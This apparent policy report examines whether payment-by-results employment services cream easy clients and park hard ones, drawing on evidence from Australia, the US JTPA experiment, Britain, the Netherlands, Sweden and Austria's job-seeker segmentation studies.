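Parking became an official concern soon after Australia contracted out its employment services in 1998. The Productivity Commission's *Independent review of the Job Network*, a government-commissioned study of the first contracted system, was published in 2002 and discussed parking in its chapter on targeting. It concluded that the network, like the more expensive programmes it replaced, had so far made no large difference to net employment, meaning jobs beyond those people would have found anyway. The finding shows that a system can pay for many placements without adding many jobs. It does not establish that providers were creaming, because help that is weak for everyone would produce the same result.

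Mark Considine, Jenny Lewis, Siobhan O'Sullivan and colleagues have surveyed frontline staff repeatedly since the late 1990s. They found that advisers' work became more standardised over time, although competition between providers was supposed to bring variety and tailored help. *The New Digital Governance of Welfare-to-Work* (Ball, Carter and colleagues, 2023) continued this research with staff in Workforce Australia. The welfare council ACOSS drew on the group's work when it argued to the 2023 inquiry that providers converge on a minimal service that gets the most employable clients into short-term jobs as cheaply as possible.

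Interviews give some idea of how this comes about. Bowman and Randrianarisoa (2018), in *On the front line*, analysed conversations with 32 staff at jobactive, the system before Workforce Australia. Caseloads had grown and outcome payments had become more important, so staff had less time for each client and a stronger reason to spend it on clients who would bring in a fee. Surveys and interviews are good evidence of these pressures but weaker evidence of how much help different clients received, since measuring that would require records of appointments and spending.

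The 2018 expert panel wanted to move the system away from "work first", the practice of getting people into any available job as fast as possible. Five years later, a parliamentary committee concluded in *Rebuilding Employment Services* (Parliament of Australia, 2023) that payments and performance rules were still driving this practice. Michael McGann, a member of the survey group, told the committee that providers were responding to the risk of losing their contracts if they did not get quick results. According to Yilabara Solutions, outcome payments rose from 70 percent of its revenue per client under jobactive to over 82 percent of payments under Workforce Australia, though the two figures may not measure exactly the same thing.

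The committee thought the heavy use of outcome payments under earlier contracts had been "reasonably effective" for people who were easier to place, but clearly not for the most disadvantaged. It pointed out that long-term unemployment had stayed high in a very strong labour market. This evidence is suggestive at best, because when jobs are plentiful, the people who can find them leave unemployment, and those who remain are on average harder to place whatever the providers do. The committee also acknowledged that it lacked the data and analytical resources to work out the best funding model in detail.

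The same caution applies to DEWR's figures on people who have been in the system for at least five years. Their share of the caseload rose from about 7 percent in 2010 to about 20 percent a decade later. It fell sharply in 2020, when unemployment jumped, then climbed again, and has been around 20 percent since 2024. Long stays could result from providers parking these clients, but also from providers trying hard to help them and having nothing that works.

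The success rate depends on how officials count. White Box Enterprises' *Employment Data for WISES* (2026), a fact sheet for social enterprises, cites the department's annual report for the finding that 11.7 percent of participants in provider services reached a 26-week outcome in 2024–25. The department's discussion paper gives 22.7 percent, but that figure covers the whole period since July 2022 and counts only people who could have achieved such an outcome. For people with disability, the rate fell from 8.6 percent in 2023–24 to 6.9 percent in 2024–25, according to *Employment services*, a page by AIHW, the national health and welfare statistics agency. That is well below the overall 11.7 percent, but people with lower chances of finding work are likely to have a lower rate anyway, so the gap alone does not show that providers neglect them.

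The most direct official description of creaming and parking came in May 2026 from DEWR, the department that writes the provider contracts. It wrote that the lack of reward for service quality, partial progress and longer routes into work encourages providers to "disproportionately focus resources" on people who are more likely to get a job, at the expense of those further from one. DEWR gives no figures for how much less help the second group gets, so its statement is better evidence that the problem exists than of its size.

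### What providers and the department wanted instead

Providers told the inquiry that they made every effort to give people personal help, but that the funding pushed them towards quick, impersonal transactions. Many asked for larger payments at the start and smaller ones for outcomes. Some of them also argued for new outcome payments at 52 weeks, because they thought 26 weeks was too short to show that a job would last.

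Upfront payments would help providers that want to do more for their hardest clients but cannot afford to wait a year or more for a fee. They would also give all providers, including bad ones, a safer income. The economist Jeff Borland told the committee that paying for outcomes can work if the outcome matches the government's aim and the fee varies with the effort each client requires, but that sorting job seekers into categories does not fully capture how different they are. Paying for inputs, he explained, avoids that difficulty but gives providers no direct incentive to achieve outcomes.

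The committee wanted a mixture of service fees and outcome payments, and saw no good reason for outcome payments to exceed half of providers' income. In the meantime it suggested adding a second service fee of about $1,200 for clients still with a provider after 12 months, and cutting outcome fees to cover the cost. In the example of the two clients, this would weaken the provider's incentive to help the man who has been out of work for six years. The provider would collect the new fee whether or not it had helped him, and the smaller outcome fee would make helping him even less profitable. The second fee could work only if someone checked that providers were spending it on help, or if providers wanted to help but were short of money.

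Providers disagreed about progress payments. The Salvation Army's employment service wanted them to make up 35 to 50 percent of all fees, while CoAct wanted to abolish them because the rules were complicated and gave staff a reason to choose activities that would trigger a payment. Paying for progress can make slow, difficult work worthwhile for providers, but if progress means completing a listed activity, they will aim to complete activities whether or not these help the job seeker.

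The department was also sceptical of some alternatives. When witnesses praised a Victorian scheme in which organisations propose their own service and price, DEWR recalled that price competition in the Job Network had produced many bids too low to pay for a decent service.

### The score or the payments

A high JSCI score is supposed to bring a job seeker more help, and it qualifies her for a provider rather than a website. Nothing in the JSCI requires providers to cream, and if they followed the intention behind the score, they would give the hardest cases the most attention.

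The payments work in the opposite direction, and they are the more likely cause of the problem. DEWR, the parliamentary committee, researchers and providers all blame them, and the arithmetic shows how a provider can still have a financial reason to park a client who is harder to place, even for a larger fee. The evidence lacks a comparison of similar clients under different fees, which would show how much of the unequal treatment the payments cause. Large caseloads and poorly trained staff could produce some of it under any fee schedule.

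Fees and ratings can correct for disadvantage only as well as the data behind them describe it, so providers have a reason to avoid clients whose barriers the Snapshot misses. More fundamentally, the JSCI predicts who will stay unemployed, while a fair fee would depend on the cost of improving that person's chances. One person may need a bus pass while another with the same score needs two years of addiction treatment. A more accurate JSCI would reduce the problem of missed barriers but do little to match fees to these costs.

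### Plans for a new system

The government is redesigning the whole system. It consulted on the discussion paper until 31 July 2026. According to DEWR's page *Employment services reform*, the aim is a service with three streams. People closest to work would use an improved online service with short periods of personal help. Contracted providers would coach people who are moderately close to work, and people furthest from work would get an intensive service, probably from local community organisations.

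The three groups look like Austria's segments, but the government intends to spend heavily on the bottom one. It has budgeted $52.6 million over five years to start the intensive service in selected places, with the first expected to open in late 2026. As in Austria, what people get there will determine whether the service helps them or just parks them. The planned activities include mentoring, volunteering and work experience. DEWR also insists that employment must remain a key goal, which should make it harder for an organisation to keep people busy indefinitely.

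Another $27.5 million over four years will fund a new assessment and its trial. The department thinks the current assessment relies too heavily on numerical scores and sends many people to the wrong service. A longer conversation with a trained assessor might well reveal what a web form misses. It would also give the assessor more discretion, which staff in the Polish offices used both to protect homeless clients and to pick the most promising ones.

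Payments are the least settled part. DEWR is considering a blend of upfront, progress and outcome payments, with a different mix for each of the two streams contractors would run. CPD's *Shaping the future of employment services* (2026), a think tank's reply to the consultation, favours mainly upfront payments, adjusted for local conditions, and flexible performance indicators that providers help design. This would make it easier to work patiently with people who face many barriers. But providers who help write their own indicators may prefer ones they can easily meet, and the government would still need a way to tell whether clients are better off than they would have been without the service.

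The department could estimate how many jobs the intensive service adds, and at what cost, if it chose some of the early locations at random or at least compared them with similar places that had to wait. It could then base the fee for clients who are hard to place on that estimate. The current provider contracts run until 2028, and Parliament of Australia's *Budget Resources* notes that major reform before then would require significant changes to them. The department therefore has time to run such a test before setting new fees for the whole country.

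## Studies of performance pay in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands and Sweden

Researchers outside Australia have had better data for measuring how much targets and payments contribute to creaming. In the United States, a randomised experiment ran alongside a system of placement targets. In the Netherlands, contracts moved in steps from partial to full payment by results, and two economists used these steps to compare outcomes.

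### An experiment beside a placement target

The American programme took its name from the Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA) of 1982, which Congress replaced in 1998. It offered classroom training, subsidised jobs and help with job search to about a million people a year, most of them poor, through more than 600 local centres. The law reserved places for "those who can benefit from, and are most in need of" them. Heckman and colleagues point out that the people who can benefit may not be those most in need, so the law contained a conflict between efficiency and need.

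The US federal government set performance targets for the share of trainees in work when they left the programme or 13 weeks later, and for their average wages. It also supplied a regression model that states could use to lower the target for a centre with clients who were harder to place in work or with a weak local economy. A centre that beat its targets could add as much as 20 to 30 percent to its budget. It could spend this money more freely than its ordinary funds, but not on staff bonuses.

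Even a centre that cared only about its trainees' long-run earnings might cream under these rules. In a year without a bonus, it could pick people who were likely to find jobs soon, win the extra money and spend it the next year on people who would gain more from training. In a formal model by Heckman and colleagues, this strategy serves the centre's aim if the bonus is large enough. But if many centres try it and few win the bonus, the programme as a whole achieves less than it would have without targets.

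The experiment took place at 16 centres that had volunteered. After staff accepted applicants, the researchers randomly assigned them to the programme or to a control group that could not use it for 18 months. Surveys recorded everyone's work and earnings after about 18 months, and a smaller sample was surveyed again after about 30 months. The difference in work and earnings between the two groups measures the programme's effect.

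### Whether the targets pointed to the people who gained most

An experiment measures the average effect on a group but not the effect on each person, because nobody can be in both the programme and the control group. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2011) dealt with this in two ways in *Do Short-Run Performance Measures Predict Long-Run Impacts?*, an update of their earlier analysis.

One method was to assume that the programme doesn't change how people rank by earnings. A woman who would rank 30th out of 100 without training also ranks 30th with it, so the effect on her is the difference in earnings between the 30th-ranked women in the two groups. The estimated effect was zero for the bottom fifth of women, who earned nothing in either group. It was about $800 over 18 months for nearly everyone above them, and larger only in the top tenth. The effect on men also varied fairly little across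 much of the range.

On these estimates, a centre that creamed among women above the bottom fifth would have changed total earnings very little, while one that served only the bottom fifth would have had no effect. But the assumption is strong. Training could have moved some women from no earnings to middling earnings while others came to earn less, and the method would miss both changes.

The other approach, comparing groups, needs no such assumption. Women on welfare gained about $3,600 over 30 months, while the estimate for other women was a loss of about $900, too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Women on welfare tended to do worse in the labour market, so a centre that creamed would have passed over the women it could help most. Men showed the opposite pattern over 18 months. Those who already had a job gained about $2,800, and those outside the labour force appeared to lose about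 $2,200. Most other differences between groups were too uncertain to interpret.

Heckman and colleagues then divided the men and women into 43 overlapping groups by race, age, schooling, recent work, welfare receipt and other traits. They compared each group's average on the official performance measures with the programme's effect on that group's earnings. If the measures were good guides to the programme's effect, groups with better averages would also have gained more from it. The table shows how much the effect on earnings differed between groups.

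| Difference between groups | Women, 18 months | Women, 30 months | Men, 18 months | Men, 30 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 more in hourly wage on leaving | −$578 | −$1,730 | +$465 | −$1,406 |
| 10 points more in work on leaving | −$12 | −$207 | +$254 | +$367 |
| $10 more in weekly earnings after 13 weeks | −$37 | −$121 | +$67 | −$208 |
| 10 points more in work after 13 weeks | +$151 | −$187 | +$258 | +$1,872 |

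Nine of the 16 figures are negative, which means that groups with better results on the measure gained less from the programme. None of the 16 differs from zero at the 5 percent significance level, though the last figure for men, the most encouraging, comes close. The researchers also looked at the effect on months in work, where the strongest relationship was in the wrong direction. Groups of women with higher starting wages gained fewer months of work from the programme, and even this relationship accounted for only about an eighth of the variation between groups.

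Waiting 13 weeks before measuring did not generally help, so counting only jobs that last, as some in Poland and Australia want to do, may not help either.

The relationships are weak partly because the experiment estimated the effect on many groups imprecisely. The test also used raw measures, whereas all the states with centres in the experiment adjusted their targets for recorded traits. That adjustment should have removed much of the reward for favouring one of these groups over another, so the study is stronger evidence against raw placement rates than against the adjusted targets the centres faced.

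Heckman and colleagues review six other American studies, four of which reached similar conclusions. One of these covered the Job Corps, a residential training programme for young people, and found that centres with high performance rankings had no larger experimental effects than those with low ones. The most favourable result came from a scheme that trained welfare recipients as home health aides, where people's employment and earnings a few months after training did predict the gains. Everyone in that scheme had similar circumstances and took the same course, so a good result was less likely to reflect who the person was or which service they had received.

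### Whom the centres enrolled

A poor measure does harm through creaming only if staff act on it. Anderson, Burkhauser and Raymond, cited by Heckman and colleagues, estimated that the placement rate in Tennessee would have fallen from 70.7 to 61.6 percent if eligible people had joined at random. Staff may not have caused this sizeable gap, since many eligible people never apply.

In *Do the Determinants of Program Participation Data Provide Evidence of Cream Skimming?*, Heckman and Smith (2011) divided entry into the programme into four steps: being eligible, knowing about the programme, applying and being accepted, and enrolling. Staff had little influence over eligibility and awareness, and most over enrolment. They combined a national survey with data from four of the centres in the experiment.

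Women who had left school before the tenth grade were about as likely to take part as women who had finished high school. More of them were eligible, but fewer had heard of the programme. Their lower awareness reduced their participation over three times as much as the acceptance and enrolment steps combined. Better publicity would therefore have done more to bring in the least educated women than changes in how staff treated applicants. Someone comparing only eligible women could miss this and blame staff for the lower participation of the least educated.

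The last step, from acceptance to enrolment, offered the best opportunity for creaming. A centre's results counted only people who had formally enrolled, so staff could use the weeks after acceptance to see who looked employable. Across the experiment, 41 percent of the men and 37 percent of the women offered the programme never enrolled. At the four centres, women with family incomes above $15,000 were 13.5 percentage points more likely to enrol than otherwise similar women with family incomes below $3,000. For men, the difference was 10.5 points. Black applicants were somewhat less likely to enrol than white applicants, though these estimates are uncertain. Differences by schooling were small.

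Creaming could produce the income gap, but so could the applicants' own decisions, since a woman with some family income can more easily spend months on a course. In 2002 Heckman and colleagues wrote that earlier work on these centres had found substantial creaming for some groups. Heckman and Smith later called the evidence "only modest", which fits these figures better.

### Caseworkers who chose the least employable

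The centre in Corpus Christi, Texas, kept good records on all applicants, including those it turned away. Heckman, Smith and Taber (1996), in *What Do Bureaucrats Do?*, used two years of these records to study which applicants were accepted, a decision that depends heavily on caseworkers. They found that staff preferred the applicants with the worst job prospects, even though the targets rewarded the opposite. They found only weak evidence that staff picked the people who would gain most.

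The targets may still have influenced the caseworkers, who might have chosen even more disadvantaged people without them. Heckman, Smith and Taber suggest that the targets may have offset staff sympathies. If so, they moved choices towards more employable applicants without producing creaming overall. But this was one centre out of more than 600, and nobody knows how typical it was.

Heckman and Smith give several reasons why creaming may have been limited more generally. Staff had their own aims, and the incentive to ignore them was weak and indirect. Local politicians, employers and community groups also wanted a say in who got places. The adjustment for client traits may have worked, leaving staff with less to gain from choosing clients on traits that researchers can observe. Staff could still have chosen clients on unrecorded traits, which these studies would have missed.

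In Cook County, Illinois, by contrast, the local centre passed the targets on to its contractors. Research by Carolyn Heinrich, summarised by Heckman and colleagues, found that a contractor's past cost per placement was the most important factor in whether it won new work. The centre also set its contractors higher targets than its own, in case some of them fell short. Caseworkers knew the targets well and prioritised high placement rates at low cost. Heinrich's research shows that the targets influenced caseworkers, but it does not measure how many harder-to-place clients lost out.

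The American studies compared groups within the programme, so they cannot show whether targets made staff work harder or run better courses for everybody. A system of targets could reward the wrong people and still do more good than having no targets, if it improved the help enough.

### Britain's nine payment groups

Britain's Work Programme tied far more money to results. Until April 2014, its contractors received a small fee for each client they took on, but the rest of their money depended on job outcomes. The government tried to prevent creaming by dividing clients into nine payment groups, mainly by the benefit they received, and paying more for groups that were harder to place in work. A contractor earned its main fee once a client had been in work for three or six months, depending on the group. It then received further payments every four weeks while the client stayed in work, up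 to a limit.

The government assigned clients at random to the two or three main contractors in each area, so the contractors could not choose who entered the scheme. They could cream only afterwards, by giving some clients more attention than others.

Chris Grayling, then employment minister, defended the payment groups as simple to run and fair as a "broad average". Carter and Whitworth tested how much people differed within each group. They used a large household survey to find people who would have belonged to four of the groups, which together covered about 90 percent of referrals. Of the 528 people they could follow for roughly a year, 18 percent moved into work that lasted long enough to earn a contractor its main fee.

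A person's payment group was almost useless for predicting whether they would find lasting work. A regression on personal characteristics did much better. About 37 percent of people in the tenth with the highest predicted chances found lasting work, compared with less than 2 percent in the tenth with the lowest. Nearly all of the variation in predicted chances was within the payment groups. Carter and Whitworth tested the regression on the same people they had used to build it, with only about 50 in each tenth, so the true contrast is probably smaller, though it would have to be much smaller for the payment groups to look adequate.

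A higher fee for the whole group does not remove this problem. Suppose that help would raise each of three clients' chances of lasting work by 10 percentage points, but would cost £300 for the first, £600 for the second and £1,500 for the third. At a fee of £4,000, the extra chance is worth £400 to the contractor, so only the first client is profitable to help. At £7,000, it is worth £700, so the contractor will also help the second client, but still not the third. The order of clients does not change, so advisers who have time for only one will still choose the first.

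Carter and Whitworth proposed new payment groups based on predicted chances of work. They preferred three broad bands to a separate price for each client, because a forecast for one person is often wrong. The bands would narrow the range of clients who carry the same fee but would not eliminate selection, because, like Australia's score, they ignore what it would cost to help each person.

Another option they list, which needs no forecast, is to raise the fee as a contractor places more of its clients, so that the last few outcomes pay the most. A contractor would still start with the easy cases, but it would have a growing reason to continue to the hard ones, including those whose difficulties do not appear in any database. The highest fee would have to cover the cost of helping them, which in the example is £15,000 for the third client.

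The household survey shows that contractors had a reason to cream, but not what they did. The main evidence of their behaviour comes from interviews. Carter and Whitworth quote the first phase of the official evaluation, which concluded that "providers are engaging in creaming and parking, despite the differential payments regime". They add that some contractors had built their own systems for sorting clients, which suggests that the official groups did not match the contractors' view of who was hard to place. In a later working paper, summarised in the University of Birmingham's *Differential payments, same old problem…*, James Rees and the same two researchers also blame intense cost pressure and very ambitious targets. These sources make a convincing case that creaming happened, but they do not show how many people it affected.

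### Dutch contracts with all the pay at risk

The Dutch study comes closer to isolating the effect of the payments. Koning and Heinrich's *Cream Skimming, Parking, and Other Intended and Unintended Effects* (2013) follows groups of unemployed and disabled workers whom the authorities assigned to private providers between 2002 and 2005, while contracts gradually moved from paying partly for results to paying only for results.

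The new terms were introduced gradually, so some groups of clients came under them earlier than others. Koning and Heinrich could therefore compare how results changed for clients under the new terms with how they changed over the same period for clients still under the old ones. This removes the effect of any economic improvement shared by both groups. The comparison can still mislead if something else affected only one group during that period, but it is much better than comparing Dutch providers with, say, British ones.

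Koning and Heinrich found that providers creamed and gamed the rules in other ways. In the 2009 version of their paper, they report that these practices had little effect on placement rates. Full payment by results appeared to raise placements among the more employable workers, but their jobs did not last any longer.

The rise in placements counts in favour of the contracts. It was measured against similar clients under weaker incentives, so it probably reflects extra placements and not just the selection of better candidates. But the extra placements came among people who already had better prospects, as one would expect if providers focused on the clients who were easiest to place. A government that mainly wanted more people in work might accept that, but one that set up the contracts to help disabled workers would have less reason to be satisfied.

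### Sweden's scored entry and fees

Sweden's Rusta och matcha ("equip and match"), which began in 2020, uses a statistical estimate of how close a job seeker is to finding work, both to help decide who enters and to set what providers earn. People estimated to be close to work are expected to manage largely with digital services, and those estimated to be very far from it get other support. People in between can join the scheme and choose a private provider, which receives a basic payment while they take part and a further payment if they move into lasting work or education. Both the assessment and the fees have several levels, with higher fees for people further from work.

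This approach is closer to what Carter and Whitworth recommended than the British groups were, because the fee depends on a person's estimated prospects rather than the type of benefit. The entry rule also keeps many of the easiest cases from reaching providers. Within each level, however, the provider earns the same for everyone, so the example of the three British clients also applies here.

Comparing job seekers just either side of a cut-off between fee levels is a good way to measure what the fees do. Their estimated prospects are almost the same, but the provider earns more for those on one side. If the higher fee buys more help, those job seekers should get more meetings and have a better chance of finding work. If both groups get the same treatment and results, the government is paying extra without any benefit.

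### When payment for placements led to creaming

The clearest reports of creaming come from Britain and the Netherlands, where much or all of contractors' pay depended on results. Under JTPA, the bonus was a modest part of a centre's budget, staff could not receive it as personal pay, and targets were adjusted for clients' recorded traits. The signs of creaming under JTPA were weak, and caseworkers in Corpus Christi favoured clients who were less likely to find work. The Polish manager who spoke of picking raisins worked under rules that let offices pay staff bonuses for good figures.

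Placement targets therefore seem to lead to creaming when strong incentives reach the people who choose clients. The comparison between countries is rough, because the programmes served different people in different economies and the researchers looked for creaming in different ways. The Dutch study is better evidence for this explanation, because the contracts changed within one country over a few years.

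Heckman and colleagues found no clear loss of efficiency from creaming under JTPA, so the stronger objection to creaming is that it is unfair to the people who miss out. Their result also weakens the usual excuse for creaming. Like the Kentucky study, it suggests that a government could give clients who are harder to help their share of places with little loss of employment.

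## Effect studies: which job seekers gain most from help

If an employment service favours people with poor prospects, fewer people may find work overall, depending on who gains most from its programmes. Every rule for allocating places rests on an assumption about who that is. Services that put the people at highest risk first assume that they gain at least as much as others, or accept that fewer people will find work in order to help those most in need. The Austrian service, AMS, assumed that people with low chances of finding work gain less than those with middling chances. Services that let caseworkers choose assume that caseworkers can tell who would gain. The AMS assumption has been tested most directly.

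### Rebuilding the Austrian segments

The AMS never put AMAS into operation, which made its plan easier to test. From 2014 to 2017, caseworkers assigned programme places without computed segments. Eppel and colleagues, at the economic research institute WIFO, later worked out which segment each client would have been in and compared the programmes' effects on the medium and low segments. If the AMS had kept most low-segment clients out of its programmes, the few who got in would have been unusual, and researchers could have learned little about the rest from their results.

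The AMS's own calculations were not available for research, so Eppel and colleagues built an approximation. It used nearly the same characteristics as AMAS, but estimated each person's chances with a regression instead of counting past clients in the same cell. Like AMAS, it based its forecasts on earlier clients, using the previous year's unemployed. The researchers lowered the cut-off for the high segment from 66 to 55 percent to bring the segments closer to the size and make-up of the real ones. The cut-off for the low segment was 30 percent, compared with 25 in AMAS. The rebuilt high segment held 13 percent of the unemployed, the medium 59 percent and the low 28 percent. Almost two-thirds of the low segment were long-term unemployed.

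A woman with a 28 percent chance of lasting work therefore counts as low in the study, though AMAS would have put her in the medium segment at the same score. Including such people in the low group probably makes any real difference between the two segments look smaller.

The study also leaves out refugees, because the records might not capture everything that affects their chances. According to the AMS, refugees were over-represented in the low segment, so the results don't cover a group that the plan would have affected heavily.

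### A twin for each participant

Because the programmes were not assigned at random, Eppel and colleagues compared participants with non-participants who had similar records. They first grouped everyone by calendar month and time out of work. Within each group, they used people's records to estimate how likely each person was to start a given programme that month. They then matched each participant with up to four people who had been about as likely to start but had not entered any programme, and compared how many participants and matches were in unsubsidised work one to five years later.

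The unusually detailed records covered 15 years of work history, the last wage, sick pay, earlier programmes, meetings with caseworkers and conditions in the local labour market. The sample for training alone included about 377,000 programme entries.

The matched people could still join a programme in a later month. The estimates therefore compare starting now with not starting now, which is the choice a caseworker faces, but they may understate the effect of a programme compared with never having it. Outcomes are also measured from the first day of the programme, so time spent on a course instead of looking for work counts against it. Participants in training and created jobs were at first less likely to be in work than the people they were matched with and overtook them only later, so judging an office after a few months would have mostly captured this early shortfall in employment.

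Even these records do not include motivation. If people who ask for a course are keener to work than the otherwise similar people they are compared with, the estimated effect of the course will include the effect of their motivation. This error does not bias the comparison between segments if it is equally large in both, but it may not be.

### Effects after three years

The table shows the percentage of people in unsubsidised work three years after the programme began. The "without" columns show the figures for the matched twins. Because of rounding, some effects differ slightly from the difference between the two percentages.

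| Programme | Medium, with | Medium, without | Effect | Low, with | Low, without | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training from outside providers | 50.5 | 46.0 | +4.5 | 23.8 | 21.5 | +2.3 |
| Course subsidies | 53.9 | 48.3 | +5.7 | 27.6 | 21.1 | +6.5 |
| Created jobs | 43.1 | 38.7 | +4.4 | 24.0 | 18.4 | +5.6 |
| Wage subsidies, favourable assumption | 66.1 | 47.8 | +18.3 | 49.0 | 25.1 | +23.9 |
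| Wage subsidies, strict assumption | 66.1 | 65.2 | +1.0 | 49.0 | 49.0 | 0.0 |

The row for created jobs shows that placement rates can be badly misleading. Among participants, 43.1 percent of the medium segment and 24.0 percent of the low segment were in work, but 38.7 percent and 18.4 percent, respectively, would have been in work anyway. The programme therefore accounted for about one in ten of the medium segment's placements and almost one in four of the low segment's. Judged by placement rates alone, created jobs would seem to work almost twice as well for the medium segment.

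Eppel and colleagues conclude that created jobs clearly do more for the low segment. That is a little too strong, because their standard errors leave some possibility that the gap between 4.4 and 5.6 points is due to chance. The smaller gap for course subsidies could also be due to chance. But the AMS's plan needed the medium segment to gain more, and the figures make it very unlikely that it did so by any useful amount in either programme. In an earlier German study of created jobs by Caliendo and colleagues, which Eppel and colleagues cite, people with more disadvantages also tended to gain more, though most of the estimates were too uncertain to settle the matter.

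The AMS was right about training from outside providers, which raised employment by 4.5 percentage points in the medium segment and 2.3 in the low segment, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Eppel and colleagues describe this as only slightly higher effectiveness in the medium segment, because the gains were about the same relative to what employment would have been without training (9.9 percent in the medium segment and 10.8 percent in the low segment). But an agency that wants to add as many jobs as possible with a fixed number of places should compare percentage points, since 100 places add four or five jobs in the medium segment and about two in the low segment. It could still have reason to favour the low segment if it valued a job there more than about twice as much as one in the medium segment.

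The argument for helping the middle group assumes that a programme multiplies everyone's odds of work by the same number. If it does, people with middling chances gain the most percentage points. Among three of the four programmes, only training came close to doing so, multiplying the odds by about 1.2 in the medium segment and 1.1 in the low one. Created jobs multiplied them by about 1.2 in the medium segment and 1.4 in the low one, and course subsidies by about 1.25 and 1.4.

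### The uncertain case of wage subsidies

Wage subsidies have the largest but least certain effects in the table. People enter this programme only by being hired, so comparing them with all similar unemployed people partly measures the benefit of having found an employer. The large estimates are valid if none of the subsidised jobs would have existed without the subsidy and the matching fully accounts for differences in who gets hired. At the other extreme, if every job would have existed anyway, participants should be compared with people who took an unsubsidised job in the same month, and the subsidy then makes almost no difference three years later.

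The true effect must lie somewhere between these. If half the jobs would have existed anyway, as WIFO had estimated for an earlier period, the effect is about 12 points in the low segment and just under 10 in the medium one. If this share, the deadweight, is the same in both segments, the low segment gains more until the share reaches about 85 percent. Eppel and colleagues argue that deadweight should be lower in the low segment, since employers are less willing to hire these people without a subsidy. They conclude that the low segment gains more whatever the level of deadweight, which goes slightly too far because the medium segment gains more under the strict assumption.

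Selection bias is a more serious concern. An employer who hires a man with a very poor record may have noticed something good about him that the records leave out. Low-segment participants may therefore differ more from the non-participants they were matched with than medium-segment participants do, and the favourable figure would then overstate the effect most in the low segment. The result is still evidence against the AMS's plan, but a trial that offered the subsidy at random would be much stronger evidence.

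### Moving a thousand places

Suppose the AMS had moved 1,000 places in each programme from the low to the medium segment. On these figures, after three years the move would have added 22 jobs through training. It would have lost 8 through course subsidies, 12 through created jobs and, if half the subsidised jobs were deadweight, about 23 through wage subsidies. Training was the largest of the four programmes, so the AMS could have added some jobs by moving training places alone. But almost three-quarters of the people in training already came from the medium segment, which limited how many places it could move.

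The example assumes that the next people from the medium segment to get places would gain as much as those who already had them. It also compares places rather than spending. A created job costs more if it lasts longer or needs more social support, as it may for low-segment participants, and Eppel and colleagues do not calculate the cost per added job in each segment. Their finding that the shift would not have brought the hoped-for efficiency is therefore convincing if a place costs about the same in both segments.

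The differences between the segments were similar for men and women, older and younger people, and other subgroups, but the size of the effects varied widely between subgroups within each segment. A service that allocated places using only the three segments would ignore most of this variation.

The gains came mainly from keeping people in the labour market who would otherwise have left it, rather than from a fall in unemployment. A service that judged its programmes by how many people left the register could miss much of this benefit, because people who give up looking for work also leave the register.

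### The counselling that was meant to replace programmes

The AMS tested its voluntary outside counselling for the low segment before AMAS was ready. *Impact Evaluation of a New Counselling and Support Programme* (Böheim, Eppel and Mahringer, 2024) evaluates the trial. Clients could use drop-in rooms with a kitchen, a repair café, exercise groups and workshops on money or health, and could choose to have individual counselling. They received job suggestions only on request.

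The trial was open to people who had been out of work for at least two years and had at least two of three further obstacles: no more than compulsory schooling, being 45 or older, and a health impairment. This group is narrower and more disadvantaged than the low segment of AMAS.

Böheim and colleagues compared 60 local offices that introduced the counselling service at the start of 2018 with 18 that had not introduced it by the end of that year. They checked how the difference between the two sets of offices had changed since earlier years. They followed everyone eligible at these offices, including people who never took part, because comparing only those who chose counselling with those who declined it would have been misleading, as the two groups probably differed in other ways. Following everyone also captures indirect effects. For example, a caseworker who has fewer clients because some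 are in counselling may do more for those who remain, who may then take jobs that the people in counselling could have had.

In the first year, eligible people at the offices with the new service spent more days unemployed than they would have without it. Their employment did not change significantly, and costs rose, although the AMS had hoped to cut them. Clients of the counselling centres remained on the unemployment register, so the extra days may partly reflect people who would otherwise have left the labour market.

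The trial is a harsh test of the counselling because the service put personal stability first, and one year is a short time for someone with debts and poor health to recover and find a job. It is also an imperfect test of the AMS's plan to replace one service with another. The offices partly added the counselling to what they already offered, and spending on caseworkers' time and expensive programmes fell too little to pay for it. A full replacement would have saved more money, but it would also have removed programmes that seem to help this segment. Böheim and colleagues recommend offering such counselling alongside the usual programmes and keeping a focus on work.

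The trial's employment results did not support the AMS's claim that intensive support often does more for this group than its programmes. The trial did not measure whether people felt better or managed their lives better, either of which would be a good reason to run a repair café.

### Putting the highest risk first

The Austrian results cast some doubt on the middle-band rule, but they do not prove that help should always go to people at the highest risk. Three studies from other countries are also relevant to the rule, and each reached a different conclusion.

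In the 1990s, Kentucky scored benefit claimants on how long their claims were expected to last and required those with the highest scores to attend re-employment services. When an office had too few places left for all the claimants with the same score, a lottery decided who had to attend. *Is the Threat of Reemployment Services More Effective than the Services Themselves?* (Black, Smith and colleagues, 2002) used these lotteries as an experiment. According to the version published in 2003, the requirement cut the time people spent on benefit by about 2.2 weeks and raised their later earnings by over $1,050.

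Most of the reduction came from claimants who left benefit around the time they learned they would have to attend, before they received any services. This is why the title refers to a threat. A warehouse worker who can find a job within two weeks may well take it to avoid a compulsory workshop, but someone with no offers in sight does not have that option.

The requirement in Kentucky evidently helped some claimants much more than others, even though its effect had no clear link to risk. Black and colleagues compared the whole range of outcomes in the two groups and found that the effect differed greatly between people who would have left benefit quickly and those who would have stayed longer. The score did not identify which claimants would gain more, so one that could predict the effect might have added jobs.

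The German experiment is the best support for the risk-first rule. *Learning about Job Search* (Altmann, Falk and colleagues, 2017) studied about 54,000 people who had recently become unemployed. Some of them, chosen at random, received a brochure by post. It said that companies were hiring, that job searches get harder with time and that many people underestimate how much their own effort helps. It also suggested ways to search and said that feeling frustrated was normal.

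People who received the brochure worked on average only 1.2 to 1.4 days more over the following year than those who did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among people whose records suggested a long spell out of work, recipients worked 4.7 days more and earned about 450 euros more, an increase of roughly 4 percent in each, so everyone else must have gained very little.

When researchers estimate risk from the same people they later compare, they can overstate how much the treatment helps high-risk job seekers. If some members of the control group have bad luck, the estimated risk rises for people like them, so the high-risk part of the control group looks worse than it should. Altmann and colleagues repeated the analysis, estimating risk on one part of the sample and effects on another, and got nearly the same answer.

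An employment service can send everybody a brochure that costs less than a euro, so it hardly needs to ration them. The study is more useful as evidence that people at risk of long unemployment can respond strongly to a small intervention than as a guide to allocating courses that cost thousands. Its participants were also German citizens aged 25 to 50 who had been out of work for only a month or two, and few of them resembled the people in the Austrian counselling trial.

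### Flanders and the people at greatest risk

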